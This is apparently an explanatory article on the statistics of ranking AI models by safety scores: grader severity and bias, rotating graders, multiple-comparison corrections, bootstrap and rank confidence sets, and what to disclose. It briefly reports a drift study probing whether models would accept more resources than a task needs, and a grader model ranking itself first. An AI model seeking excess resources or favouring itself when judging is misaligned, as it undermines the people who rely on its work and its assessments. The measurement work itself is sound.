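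The coefficient also depends on which systems the study compares. For this reason, *EveTAR* (2017), which describes a test collection for search engines, uses it only to judge how reliable a specific ranking is. Systems with similar scores have little variance between them, which lowers the ceiling even if the graders behave exactly as before. When Anand counted the 14 models instead of the 42 configurations, MT-Bench's ceiling with all nine graders fell from 0.60 to 0.40. A safety pilot compares models, often similar ones, so the lower figure is more relevant.

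For a pilot, the minimum detectable difference is more useful because it doesn't depend on how far apart the other systems are. On MT-Bench, it was 0.63 points out of 5 with one grader and 30 prompts. The published variances imply that unlimited prompts would lower it only to about 0.47. Anand collected 17 MT-Bench improvements from other papers, and all of them were below the detectable difference, with a median of 0.17 points.

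Better instructions helped more than extra prompts could. Using MT-Bench's own instructions, 10-point scale and reference answers raised the ceiling for a matched set of systems and prompts from 0.62 to 0.80 and reduced the number of graders needed from 18 to 3. A safety pilot can also improve its instructions, but it rarely has a reference answer for how a model should respond.

In a smaller test, four graders compared each of 12 systems with a fixed opponent and chose the better answer. After dropping incomplete data, Anand had 11 systems, and the single-grader ceiling rose to 0.986. In these pairwise comparisons, however, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The size of this effect varied between systems, so a team has to run every comparison in both orders.

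Anand concludes that one grader is enough for pairwise comparisons, but the ceiling is high mainly because the systems differed so much, with win rates from 10 to 87 per cent. The model-by-grader interaction still had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, close to the 3 points assumed for the pilot, so one grader with unlimited prompts would need a gap of about 9.2 points to tell two models apart. Anand gives a gap of 9.8 points for 805 prompts and attributes its size to the number of prompts, but the paper's own variances show that nearly all of it comes from the grader.

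These results come from a single-author preprint and concern general answer quality, not harm. The limit follows from the formula, so it should also apply to safety, but its size may differ. Harm graders might agree more than quality graders on plain refusals and less on borderline answers.

Sometimes adding test items helps far less. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies probes, tools that read a property from a model's internal activity, and finds that results depend heavily on the wrapper, the text placed around each test item. Unlimited items would raise the coefficient only from 0.018 to 0.021, while unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.541.

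### The level of a score and the gap between two

The grader's severity no longer cancels out when a team wants to show that C stays below a fixed limit. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied the level of a safety score on AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons. Four models answered 36 prompts, giving 141 usable prompt-answer pairs. Three graders marked each pair under several wordings of the instructions. The table shows the sources of variance in the average score.

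| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| General severity of the graders | 43.8% |
| Differences between prompt-answer pairs within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Pair-by-grader interaction | 16.7% |
| Wording-by-grader interaction | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | under 0.5% |
| Regrades | under 0.5% |

Wording had almost no effect of its own but a noticeable one in combination with particular graders, which fits what Weng and colleagues found.

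Messing projected that three graders with three wordings each would cut the standard error by 49 per cent compared with one grader and one wording, at nine times the cost. Five wordings and eight verdicts from each of the three graders would cost 120 times as much as the basic design and reduce the standard error by only another 5 per cent. At the original cost, dropping some prompt-answer pairs to pay for more graders would reduce the standard error by 9 per cent.

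These projections don't show how many graders a ranking needs. The largest source, severity, cancels when the same graders mark all the models. The source that matters for a ranking, the model-by-grader interaction, isn't in the table, because Messing treats each prompt-answer pair as a separate item without regard to which model wrote it. A grader's consistent dislike of one model would appear as part of the pair-by-grader interaction. The projection formula assumes that this interaction averages out over more pairs, but a consistent dislike would not. Messing acknowledges that the framework doesn't currently capture interactions between tested models and graders. (MLCommons paid his salary for this work.)

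In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the 80 MT-Bench questions ten times each and also graded all the answers. The paper attributes more than 94 per cent of the variance in each model's score to the choice of grader, but that figure combines severity with the model-by-grader interaction. In an analysis of variance on the 25 published averages, one for each pair of tested model and grader, the tested models account for 43 per cent of the variation, severity for 35 per cent and the interaction, which is the only one of the three that can reorder the models, for 22 per cent.

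The choice of grader changed which model came first here. Three of the five graders ranked Gemini 3 Flash first, as did the panel's average, but one ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first and GPT-5.2 ranked itself first. The panel's averages for these three models were only 0.14 points apart on a scale from 1 to 10.

### What 1,800 calls can buy

The invented pilot made 300 calls to the tested models and 300 to the grader. Suppose the team can now afford 1,800 calls in total, including a fresh start on everything. The earlier sections put the variance of the difference between B and C on one prompt at 0.11, with 0.04 between prompts and 0.07 within them. Suppose that 0.03 of the within-prompt part is the grader's reaction to single answers, including regrade noise. Adding the 3-point interaction gives:

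variance of the gap = 0.04/n + 0.04/(n×k) + 0.03/(n×k×g) + 0.0018/g

The last figure is 2 × 0.03². The next table applies the formula to several designs.

| Design | Total calls | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap (5% level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pilot: 60 prompts, one answer, one grader | 600 | 6.0 points | 11.8 points |
| 60 prompts, three answers, one grader | 1,800 | 5.3 points | 10.5 points |
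| 180 prompts, one answer, one grader | 1,800 | 4.9 points | 9.6 points |
| 60 prompts, one answer, five graders | 1,800 | 4.2 points | 8.3 points |
| 90 prompts, one answer, three graders | 1,800 | 4.0 points | 7.8 points |
| Unlimited prompts, one grader | unlimited | 4.2 points | 8.3 points |

Spending the budget on more answers per prompt improves precision the least. The best of these designs, with 90 prompts and three graders, is more precise than one grader with unlimited prompts. For 80 per cent power, the gaps in the last column have to be about 1.4 times as large.

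The calls don't all cost the same. Adding graders is more attractive if a specialist has to write each prompt, and less attractive if the grader is an expensive frontier model. A team that already has the 300 stored answers can add two graders with 600 calls and no new answers, which lowers the standard error from 6.0 to 4.6 points.

Anand's projections for MT-Bench also favour a mixture of prompts and graders. The best design has 30 prompts and four graders for a budget of 120 verdicts per system, and 108 prompts and ten graders for a budget of 1,080. At every budget, it was best to collect one verdict from each grader on each prompt. The paper advises adding graders before prompts, although the number of prompts in its best designs grows faster than the number of graders. That advice makes sense for a team that already has many prompts and only one grader.

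When every grader marks every answer, precision improves slowly as the budget grows. A team that quadruples the number of verdicts does best by roughly doubling both the prompts and the graders. This halves the variance and lowers the standard error by about 30 per cent, whereas quadrupling the sample in a simple survey would halve the standard error.

### Giving each prompt to a different grader

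The team can avoid much of this trade-off by rotating the graders. With 180 prompts and three graders, each grader marks 60 prompts. All five models' answers to a given prompt go to the same grader, so that severity still cancels. The interaction averages over three graders, as before, but each answer needs only one verdict:

variance of the gap = 0.11/180 + 0.0018/3

This gives a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 4.0 for the best design in the table, from the same 1,800 calls. Rotation would also have helped the original pilot. Splitting its 60 prompts among three graders would have lowered the standard error from 6.0 to 4.9 points without extra calls, the same reduction as tripling the number of prompts with one grader.

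Zhu and colleagues tested a version of this design. They repeatedly sampled five verdicts per question for each model from their MT-Bench data, and checked how often the top-ranked model differed from the one ranked first by the full panel of five graders.

| How the graders share the verdicts | Wrong model first |
|---|---|
| One grader gives all the verdicts | 51% |
| A random grader gives each verdict | 33% |
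| All five graders mark one answer | 27% |
| The five graders take turns on five different answers | 20% |

With 50 verdicts per question, rotation put the wrong model first 0.2 per cent of the time, while a single grader still did so about half the time. This is because, in the full data, two of the five graders rank a different model first. A third grader has Gemini and the weakest model, Qwen, almost exactly tied, so which of them it ranks higher is close to random.

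The comparison favours rotation somewhat, because the correct answer was defined as the average of the same five graders. It also counts only the cost of verdicts, although new answers cost money too. On MindEval, a benchmark of 50 simulated therapy scenarios, a single grader put the wrong model first 20 per cent of the time, while every method that used several graders put the right model first every time.

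Zhu and colleagues recommend shuffling the prompts before assigning graders. Otherwise one grader might get all the fraud prompts and another all the harassment prompts, and the team couldn't separate the grader's effect from the topic's. Rotation also makes it harder to investigate disagreements, because no two graders mark the same answer. A pilot team could have all three graders mark the answers to 30 random prompts, then rotate the graders across the rest.

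Small gaps are still hard to detect with rotation. To detect the five-point gap between B and C with 80 per cent power, the standard error has to be about 1.8 points. With fewer than six graders, the interaction alone would push the standard error above that. With ten graders in rotation, the team would need about 800 prompts.

### How far to trust the estimates

All these projections rely on variances that a small pilot estimates badly. The estimated interaction of 2.2 points, from two graders and five models, is based on four independent pieces of information (degrees of freedom). If the effects follow a normal distribution, its 95 per cent interval runs from 1.3 to 6.3 points. With one grader and unlimited prompts, the smallest significant gap could therefore be anywhere from 3.7 to 17.6 points. An estimate of 3 points from three graders would have an interval of 2.0 to 5.7 points.

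Severity is even harder to estimate, since three graders provide only two degrees of freedom. The true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate, and this uncertainty also affects the 43.8 per cent that Messing reports. When he left out each grader in turn, the share of variance from all the grader terms together stayed between 68 and 83 per cent. No single grader was therefore responsible for the result, but three other graders might not give a similar one.

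Variance estimates are also biased towards zero when they rest on fewer than five groups, according to *Fixed or random?*, a simulation study from ecology. A team running a pilot with three graders would therefore tend to underestimate how much the choice of grader matters. In *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, Gomes (2022) found in simulations that having few groups barely affected the main estimates or the uncertainty around them. That is probably less reassuring here, because the uncertainty of a gap between models depends directly on the interaction, whose variance is hard to estimate with few graders.

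The usual calculation subtracts an estimate of the noise from the observed variation, so it can produce a negative variance. Zhu and colleagues set negative values to zero, as they did for the random variation in Gemini's and Claude's answers on MT-Bench. Anand does the same when reporting shares of variance, but keeps the negative value when calculating detectable differences, so that rounding up to zero can't distort them. If a pilot gives zero for the model-by-grader interaction, that means only that the pilot was too small to measure it.

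The sum of effects also describes yes/no verdicts only roughly, because it assumes that the interaction is equally large for all models. A rate of 5 per cent can vary less than one of 35 per cent, as Zhang's experiment showed with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. A single figure of 3 points is therefore probably too high for the gap between A and B and too low for the gap between D and E.

A Bayesian analysis can carry these uncertainties through to the final result. *Skewed Score* (2025) uses simulated data to show how a single statistical model can estimate both the tested models' performance and the graders' severity and biases. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) calculates reliability coefficients from the full range of plausible variances instead of a single estimate for each, so every projected design gets a range of coefficients.

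A simpler precaution is to repeat the calculation with a low and a high value for the interaction. If the interaction is 1 point instead of 3, 180 prompts with one grader have a standard error of 2.8 points and 90 prompts with three graders have one of 3.3, which reverses the order of the two designs. Rotating three graders over 180 prompts gives 2.6 points and is still the best choice, so a team can choose rotation without knowing the size of its interaction.

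### Graders as a sample or as a fixed choice

Dividing the interaction by the number of graders treats the graders as a random sample from a larger population, although teams choose them for their quality, price and availability. Whether to treat them as random depends on what the team wants to claim. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* explains that a fixed effect describes only the groups in the data, while a random effect also allows predictions about new groups.

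If the team claims only that B has a lower harmful-response rate than C according to one named grader, the grader is fixed. Its interaction with B and C is part of the result, so the last term of the formula disappears. With enough prompts, the team could establish even a tiny gap. In a paired comparison, 347 prompts would be enough for the five-point gap. But the result would not show whether B also has a lower rate than C according to another grader.

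If the team claims that B is safer under any reasonable grader, the graders are a sample and the interaction counts as error. Song and colleagues treat their examiners as a sample in this way. The examiners were seven language models, four from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic, so they hardly represent all possible graders.

A team may have a short list of acceptable graders and use only some of them. Zhu and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the interaction's variance by (P − g) / (P − 1), where P is the number of acceptable graders and g is the number used. If the team uses three of six, the correction lowers the smallest significant gap with unlimited prompts from 4.8 to 3.7 points. If it uses all six, that gap falls to zero because no acceptable grader has been left out.

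Messing calls graders fixed because researchers choose them deliberately, but he adds a term for variation among graders to the projected error. The resulting intervals allow for new graders. He notes that they are too wide if the team cares only about its own panel of graders. In that case, the intervals covered the correct value 99 to 100 per cent of the time.

For a public ranking, it is usually better to treat the graders as a sample, because readers will assume that a safety claim holds beyond one grader. The report then has to include the list of acceptable graders. In Anand's study, dropping three of the nine graders raised MT-Bench's ceiling from 0.60 to 0.80, outside the original 95 per cent interval of 0.46 to 0.72. The interval describes the uncertainty for one list of graders and doesn't account for changes to that list.

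Graders should also be different models. When Anand ran one grader through two providers, the two versions differed in how they treated the systems only 1.4 to 5.0 per cent as much as two different current models did. In a separate panel of five open models, models from different families disagreed about twice as much as models from the same family. Using three versions of one developer's model as graders would therefore understate disagreement and make the ranking look more stable than it is.

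Even quite different graders can make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine graders on questions with known answers and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. The design-effect formula for paraphrased prompts also applies to graders, so nine with this correlation are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent graders. Adding more graders with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21, at which ten graders are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

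These results are consistent with the division by g in the error formula, because the formula covers only the ways in which graders differ from one another. When Anand averaged graders in groups of two and three, the interaction shrank almost exactly as predicted. But a mistake that all the graders make about model B shifts the panel's average without affecting any of the variances, and adding graders doesn't reduce it. Part of the budget therefore has to go to human labels.

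## From scores to a ranking that can be trusted

A ranking of five models contains ten claims, one for each pair. Showing that E is worse than A does not establish the order of B and C, and one wrong pair makes the whole ranking wrong. Whether the ranking is correct therefore depends mostly on the closest pairs.

B and C are five points apart. With a correlation of 0.5 between their verdicts, that gap has a standard error of about 4.3 points. If the true gap is five points, a repeat of the pilot with 60 new prompts would reverse the two models about 12 per cent of the time, counting half of the ties as reversals. The chance of a reversal is about 7 per cent for A and B, 15 per cent for C and D, and under 1 per cent for D and E. All four neighbouring pairs would keep their order in about two out of three repeats.

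Even this is optimistic, because five points is the measured gap, which may differ from the true gap. Counting the error in both the pilot and the repeat raises the chance of reversing B and C to about 20 per cent.

### Testing ten pairs at once

If five models were equally safe and a team tested all ten pairs at the 5 per cent level, it would find at least one false difference about 29 per cent of the time. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance to at most 5 per cent by dividing the level by the number of tests, so a pair counts as different only if its p-value is 0.005 or lower.

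The difference between A and E easily meets the 0.005 threshold. Even in the least favourable case, where they failed on entirely different prompts, the discordant prompts split 3 to 21 and the exact McNemar p-value is 0.0003.

Holm's procedure is slightly less strict. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/10, the second with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The table shows the results for the pilot, using mid-p values and assuming that the models' failures overlap about as much as a correlation of 0.5 would produce.

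| Pair | Discordant prompts | p-value | Holm's limit | Separated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and E | 0 to 18 | 0.000004 | 0.0050 | yes |
| B and E | 0 to 15 | 0.00003 | 0.0056 | yes |
| C and E | 1 to 13 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | yes |
| A and D | 0 to 9 | 0.002 | 0.0071 | yes |
| D and E | 2 to 11 | 0.013 | 0.0083 | no |
| A and C | 0 to 6 | 0.016 | – | no |
| B and D | 1 to 7 | 0.039 | – | no |
| A and B | 1 to 4 | 0.22 | – | no |
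| B and C | 2 to 5 | 0.29 | – | no |
| C and D | 3 to 6 | 0.34 | – | no |

Seven pairs would pass without a correction, but only four pass with the Holm correction. Bonferroni gives the same four here, but Holm is the better default because it never separates fewer pairs than Bonferroni and sometimes separates more.

The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every pair of models, even if the report discusses only neighbours in the ranking, because the scores determine which models are neighbours. In his reanalysis of nine models, Chandrahas corrected for all 36 pairs, although he highlighted only eight.

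Checking the results repeatedly creates a similar problem. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Methods designed for a single check at the 5 per cent level produced at least one false statement in 30 to 51 per cent of runs. A team that stops testing once the order looks clear runs this risk.

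Their solution treats evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets, prompt by prompt, that one model will do better than another. If that model isn't better, the gambler's money can't be expected to grow, and it has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting stake. The method applies this rule to whole orderings of the models. It discards an ordering when the average winnings against it reach 20 times the stake, then reports only what the remaining orderings all share. The team can check the results after every prompt, but in a small pilot this makes it much harder to tell models apart. With the overlaps in the table and the method's default bets, it would separate only A from E. A pilot team does better to fix the number of prompts in advance and check the results once.

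### Redrawing the prompts

The bootstrap shows how the order might change with other prompts. The software draws 60 prompts at random from the pilot's 60, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates all five rates, ranks the models, and repeats the whole process thousands of times. The reversal rate for B and C is the share of draws in which C ranks as safer than B.

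Each draw has to take whole prompts, keeping all five models' verdicts on each prompt together. Drawing each model's verdicts separately would lose the benefit of the paired comparison and raise the rate for B and C from about 12 to 20 per cent. If the pilot contains several wordings of one scenario, the software should draw whole scenarios.

With the overlaps in the table, C would come out ahead of B in about 9 per cent of draws and tie with it in another 8 per cent. The bootstrap would never reverse A and C, because there was no prompt on which A failed and C didn't. Yet Holm's procedure can't separate A and C, and a zero reversal rate in a small pilot may only mean that the pilot happened to contain no such prompt.

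Reversal rates are also easy to misread. If B and C were equally safe, new pilots would put each one ahead equally often. But the bootstrap treats the measured gap as the true one, so its reversal rate for two equal models could be anywhere between 0 and 50 per cent, and would be below 5 per cent in about one pilot in ten. The rate behaves like an uncorrected one-sided p-value, so a low rate for one pair out of ten is weak evidence that those two models differ.

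Hall and Miller (2009) proved in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* that the ordinary bootstrap can misjudge the uncertainty of ranks when some of the true scores are tied or nearly tied, however large the sample. Drawing fewer items than the sample contains can fix this, but the analyst has to choose how many. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) draw a number equal to the number of tasks raised to the power of 0.9. For the pilot, that means 39 prompts per draw and gives a reversal rate of 17 per cent for B and C. That rate is only a rough guide, because the theory behind the method applies to large samples.

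Their results for public leaderboards show how poorly a small benchmark separates models. On two benchmarks with 50 tasks each, the top group included five of seven models on one and 19 of 81 on the other. On SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks, it included 13 of 173. The size of the group depends on the confidence level. The 13 models came from ranges containing at least 80 per cent of each model's simulated ranks, and at 99 per cent the group grew to 29.

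Xu and colleagues also estimated how much luck raised the leader's score. A model that ranks first among models with similar scores has usually been lucky, and they put the effect at 3.1 and 3.9 points on the two 50-task benchmarks. A's 5 per cent in the pilot is therefore probably a little too low. The team can correct this by testing A again on new prompts.

### What the bootstrap leaves out

Every redrawn pilot contains the same grader's verdicts. If the grader is unusually strict with C, C looks worse in almost every draw, and the order appears stable in the bootstrap. In the check on the stored answers, the second grader marked ten of B's answers and eight of C's as harmful. Redrawing prompts with the second grader's verdicts would favour C instead.

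In the earlier formula, including a model-by-grader interaction of 3 points raises the standard error of the gap between B and C from 4.3 to 6.0 points. Even if the true gap is exactly five points, the chance that new prompts and a new grader would reverse their order rises from about 12 to 20 per cent.

Berriche and colleagues found much larger effects in their audit of cybersecurity benchmarks. Replacing the original scoring methods with a standard one moved models by three or more places in 35 cases. When the researchers redrew the questions, each move kept its direction in at least 97.7 per cent of draws, so the choice of questions couldn't explain the moves.

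Two or three graders are too few to redraw in the same way. It is more useful to report the ranking under each grader, and to add the interaction to the standard error if the claim extends to other graders.

### A range of possible ranks

A confidence set for a rank contains the ranks a model could plausibly hold. In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) rank places rather than models, but the method is the same. They calculate intervals for the gaps between every pair of places, wide enough that all the intervals are correct at once 95 per cent of the time. For each place, they then count how many others are clearly better and how many are clearly worse. If Trenton is one of five places, and one of the others is clearly better and one clearly worse, its confidence set is ranks 2 to 4.

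The width of the intervals comes from simulating the largest error among all the gaps. For five models, it is about 2.7 standard errors on either side, compared with 1.96 for a single gap and 2.8 with Bonferroni. The free R package *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) does this calculation from the scores and their covariances. The resulting confidence sets for the ranks remain valid when scores are nearly tied, unlike sets based on simply bootstrapping the ranks.

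For the pilot, this method and Holm's procedure separate the same four pairs. With 1 as the safest place, they give:

| Tested model | Measured rank | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 to 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 or 5 |

These sets are simultaneous, which means that all five are correct together at least 95 per cent of the time. If the team asked only about E's rank, it would need to correct for just the four pairs that include E. Holm's limit for the last of these is 0.05, so D and E are separated as well, which puts E in fifth place. This smaller correction is valid only if the team chose the question before seeing which model did worst.

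The sets of possible ranks also depend on what counts as an independent observation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. When they counted every combination of question and wording as a separate observation, each model had only one possible rank. When they treated the subjects as the sample, the models' possible ranks overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. The second analysis is the relevant one for a claim about new subjects.

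### Reporting models that cannot be separated

One way to show which pairs of models the data separate is to give each model one or more letters, with two models sharing a letter if the test can't distinguish them. Ranges of ranks don't show this.

| Tested model | Harmful-response rate | Group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | a |
| B | 10% | a, b |
| C | 15% | a, b |
| D | 20% | b, c |
| E | 35% | c |

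The groups overlap because the pilot can sometimes separate two models from each other even when it can't separate either from a third. For example, it can separate A from D, but not A from B or B from D.

Many leaderboards use tiers that don't overlap, which loses information. Xu and colleagues put neighbouring models in one tier as long as their rank ranges all share a place. For the ranges above, this rule puts A to D in the first tier and E in the second, which hides the difference between A and D. Khosravi and Huo put a model in a lower tier if at least one model in the tier above is clearly better. With the same four separated pairs, their rule puts A, B and C in the first tier and D and E in the second, although the test can't separate C from D. For five models, the letters take up no more space than tiers and avoid both problems.

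### Why a high rank correlation can mislead

Many papers summarise stability with a single correlation between rankings. With five models, Kendall's tau can take only 11 values, from 1 down to −1 in steps of 0.2. Two random orders have a tau of 0.8 or higher about 4 per cent of the time.

A high average tau can also come entirely from the top and bottom models. Suppose A always comes first and E last, while B, C and D come out in random order. Seven of the ten pairs always match and the other three match half of the time, so tau averages 0.7. *Benchmark^2* (2026), a paper on measuring the quality of benchmarks, counts an average above 0.7 as high stability, so a ranking with an arbitrary middle would be exactly at the threshold. In Zhang's results, too, nearly all the instability was among the middle models.

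*RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict the effects of changes to a company, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.92 (interval 0.50 to 0.92) between 12 models' ranks on the benchmark and on real changes. The same five models led both rankings and the same three came last, but the models ranked fourth to eighth on the real changes had almost equal scores. One model fell from second to fifth place.

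Subsampling can make the correlation look even better. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports an average tau of 0.89 for the top ten models with half of its 899 questions, and 0.97 with 90 per cent of them. A random half differs from the full set by about as much as the full set differs from unlimited questions, so 0.89 is a fair guide to sampling error. A 90 per cent sample differs from the full set by only a third as much, so 0.97 understates that error. Despite these high correlations, the paper states that the benchmark can't resolve gaps below about two points. Reversal rates for named pairs of models are more informative than these averages.

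### Entering one model twice

A simple control is to enter the same model twice under different names. The true gap between the two entries is zero, so any measured gap comes from randomness in the model's answers, the grader's inconsistency or a fault in the set-up.

Suppose B has the within-prompt variance of 0.03 assumed earlier. The gap between its two entries would have a standard deviation of 1.9 answers, and about 19 per cent of the time it would be at least three answers, which is the gap between B and C. One duplicate gives only one gap between runs of the same model, so it is better to run all five models twice, which takes 300 more answers.

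Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses this control when testing whether a model's safety behaviour changes after further training. Each of 40 combinations of model and settings answered every question twice. On 180 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would accept more resources than its task needs, the two sets of answers typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

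The duplicate should go through the same process as a separate model. In Kaplan's study, readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to about three points between servers, and two runs on one server would not have shown this difference. If a team tests its models on different days or through different providers, it should split the duplicates across those days or providers too.

This control can't measure all the noise in a ranking. Both entries are the same model answering the same prompts, so the control doesn't show how two different models would react to particular prompts. A grader's bias for or against the model affects both entries equally and cancels out. Kaplan relies on this cancellation, because he compares a model with a modified version of itself. He found that the grader's inconsistency accounted for only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability, and concluded that adding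 questions helps more than improving the grader. His conclusion is reasonable for that comparison, but it doesn't carry over to a ranking of unrelated models, where a grader's bias may differ from one model to the next.

### "No difference found" and "shown to be equivalent"

The pilot found no significant difference between B and C, but a difference of 12 points is still plausible. To show that two models are practically equivalent, a team has to decide before the test what gap would be too small to matter. It then calculates a 90 per cent interval for the measured gap. If the whole interval lies within that margin on either side of zero, the models are equivalent at the 5 per cent level. (The interval is 90 per cent because the team tests each side separately at 5 per cent.)

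The interval for B and C runs from −2 to +12 points. With a margin of five points, the pilot shows neither a difference nor equivalence, so the report should call the pair unresolved. If both models had a true rate of 12.5 per cent, about 375 prompts would give an 80 per cent chance of showing that they were equivalent within five points.

Kaplan reports the smallest equivalence margin that each result would satisfy. One of his models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before answering. After training on medical advice of which 75 per cent was harmful, it gave acceptable answers to the self-interest questions 1.2 percentage points less often than after training on correct advice. The interval for this difference lay within three points of zero, which supports a claim of near-equivalence. In another comparison, with 25 per cent harmful advice and reasoning switched off, acceptable answers fell by 4.7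 points, and the test couldn't rule out a drop of more than five. Kaplan treats that result only as a failure to detect a change.

He used a five-point margin as a reference when planning the experiments, but acknowledges that he didn't fix it before measuring. A pilot team should write down its margin before measuring, since it is easy to choose one afterwards that fits the result.

A finding that two models are equivalent also holds only under the conditions tested. With reasoning switched off, the same model trained on 75 per cent harmful advice gave acceptable answers less often than the version trained on correct advice, by 30 percentage points.

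*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four safety benchmarks covering three risk categories and found no evidence that the rankings agreed. According to the paper, this is consistent with the benchmarks measuring independent kinds of safety. But the benchmarks it ran locally used only 50 samples per model, and noisy scores weaken the correlation even between rankings that truly agree, so the result leaves open how closely the four benchmarks are related.

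### What each size of test can support

The next table gives the number of prompts needed for three claims, each stronger than the last, to have an 80 per cent chance that every comparison the claim requires is statistically significant. It assumes that the pilot's measured rates are the true ones, that the correlation between models' verdicts is about 0.5, and that each model answers each prompt once. The calculation for the first claim uses the 5 per cent level for each of model E's four comparisons and assumes that the team suspected E in advance. The calculations for the other two use the Bonferroni threshold for ten pairs.

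| Claim | Smallest gap | With one named grader | For graders in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| E is the least safe | 15 points | 75 prompts | 100 prompts, 3 graders |
| All pairs at least 10 points apart are in the right order | 10 points | 200 prompts | 400 prompts, 6 graders |
| The full order from A to E is right | 5 points | 870 prompts | 2,500 prompts, 20 graders |

The last column adds a model-by-grader interaction of 3 points and rotates the graders, so each answer still needs only one verdict. With one grader, no number of prompts would support the second or third claim for graders in general, because of the single-grader ceiling. Twenty graders that really differ from one another would be hard to find, so on these assumptions the full order can't be established in practice.

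The figures change a lot with the assumptions. If the interaction were 1.5 points, five graders would be enough instead of 20. If neighbouring models were 2.5 points apart instead of five, ranking all the models would take roughly four times as many prompts, even with one named grader. So a team should put its own rates, correlation and interaction into the formula rather than copy the table.

### When only the best or worst model matters

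Many decisions don't need a full order. A company that wants to remove an unsafe model from its list only needs to identify E, not to order B and C. Under the same assumptions, that takes 75 prompts instead of 870. Showing that A is the safest would take about 230, because A and B are only five points apart.

Khosravi and Huo's method saves more testing by dropping each model once the team has enough results to answer its question about that model. For example, a team that wants to know only which models are among the safest three can stop testing a model as soon as it is clear whether that model is one of them.

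A shortlist may be enough too. In the pilot, A, B and C could each be the safest, since no other model is clearly better than any of them. Choosing A is still sensible, because on this grader's scores B could be safer by only about one point (the one-sided 95 per cent limit). Allowing for a different grader raises that limit to about four points, which the company may or may not accept.

This is a good argument for limiting what a small pilot tries to establish. It doesn't justify publishing all five places, because readers will also use the middle of the table. If a pilot is designed to find the worst model, its report should identify that model and leave the other four unranked.

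### What to disclose

*SafetyRepro* (2026) reports that changing only the test software's settings could put three open models in all six possible orders on XSTest, an alignment benchmark. A claim that one model is safer than another is therefore hard to check without those settings. The report should give the exact model versions, test dates, temperature, standing instructions, number of answers per prompt and length limits. It also has to explain where the prompts came from, how the team selected them and which ones are variants of the same scenario.

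Readers need to know the grader's model version, settings, full instructions and definition of harm, as well as the rule for unclear or unreadable verdicts. The report should also give, for each tested model, the results of regrading and of any second grader or human check. If a grader comes from the same developer as a tested model, the report should mention it.

The most useful data to release are the verdicts on each prompt, which let others redo the paired tests. If the prompts are too dangerous to publish, the team can replace them with ID numbers and still release the verdicts. Miller recommends a table showing, for each pair of models, the difference in score, its standard error, its 95 per cent interval and the correlation between the two models' scores.

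The team should also state how many models it tested (including any it left out), how often it looked at the results, which correction it used, and when it set the number of prompts and the smallest gap that matters. The pilot's main result could then read: "On these 60 prompts and with this grader, E gave harmful answers more often than A, B and C, and D did so more often than A. The other six pairs are unresolved. The intervals don't account for a change of grader."
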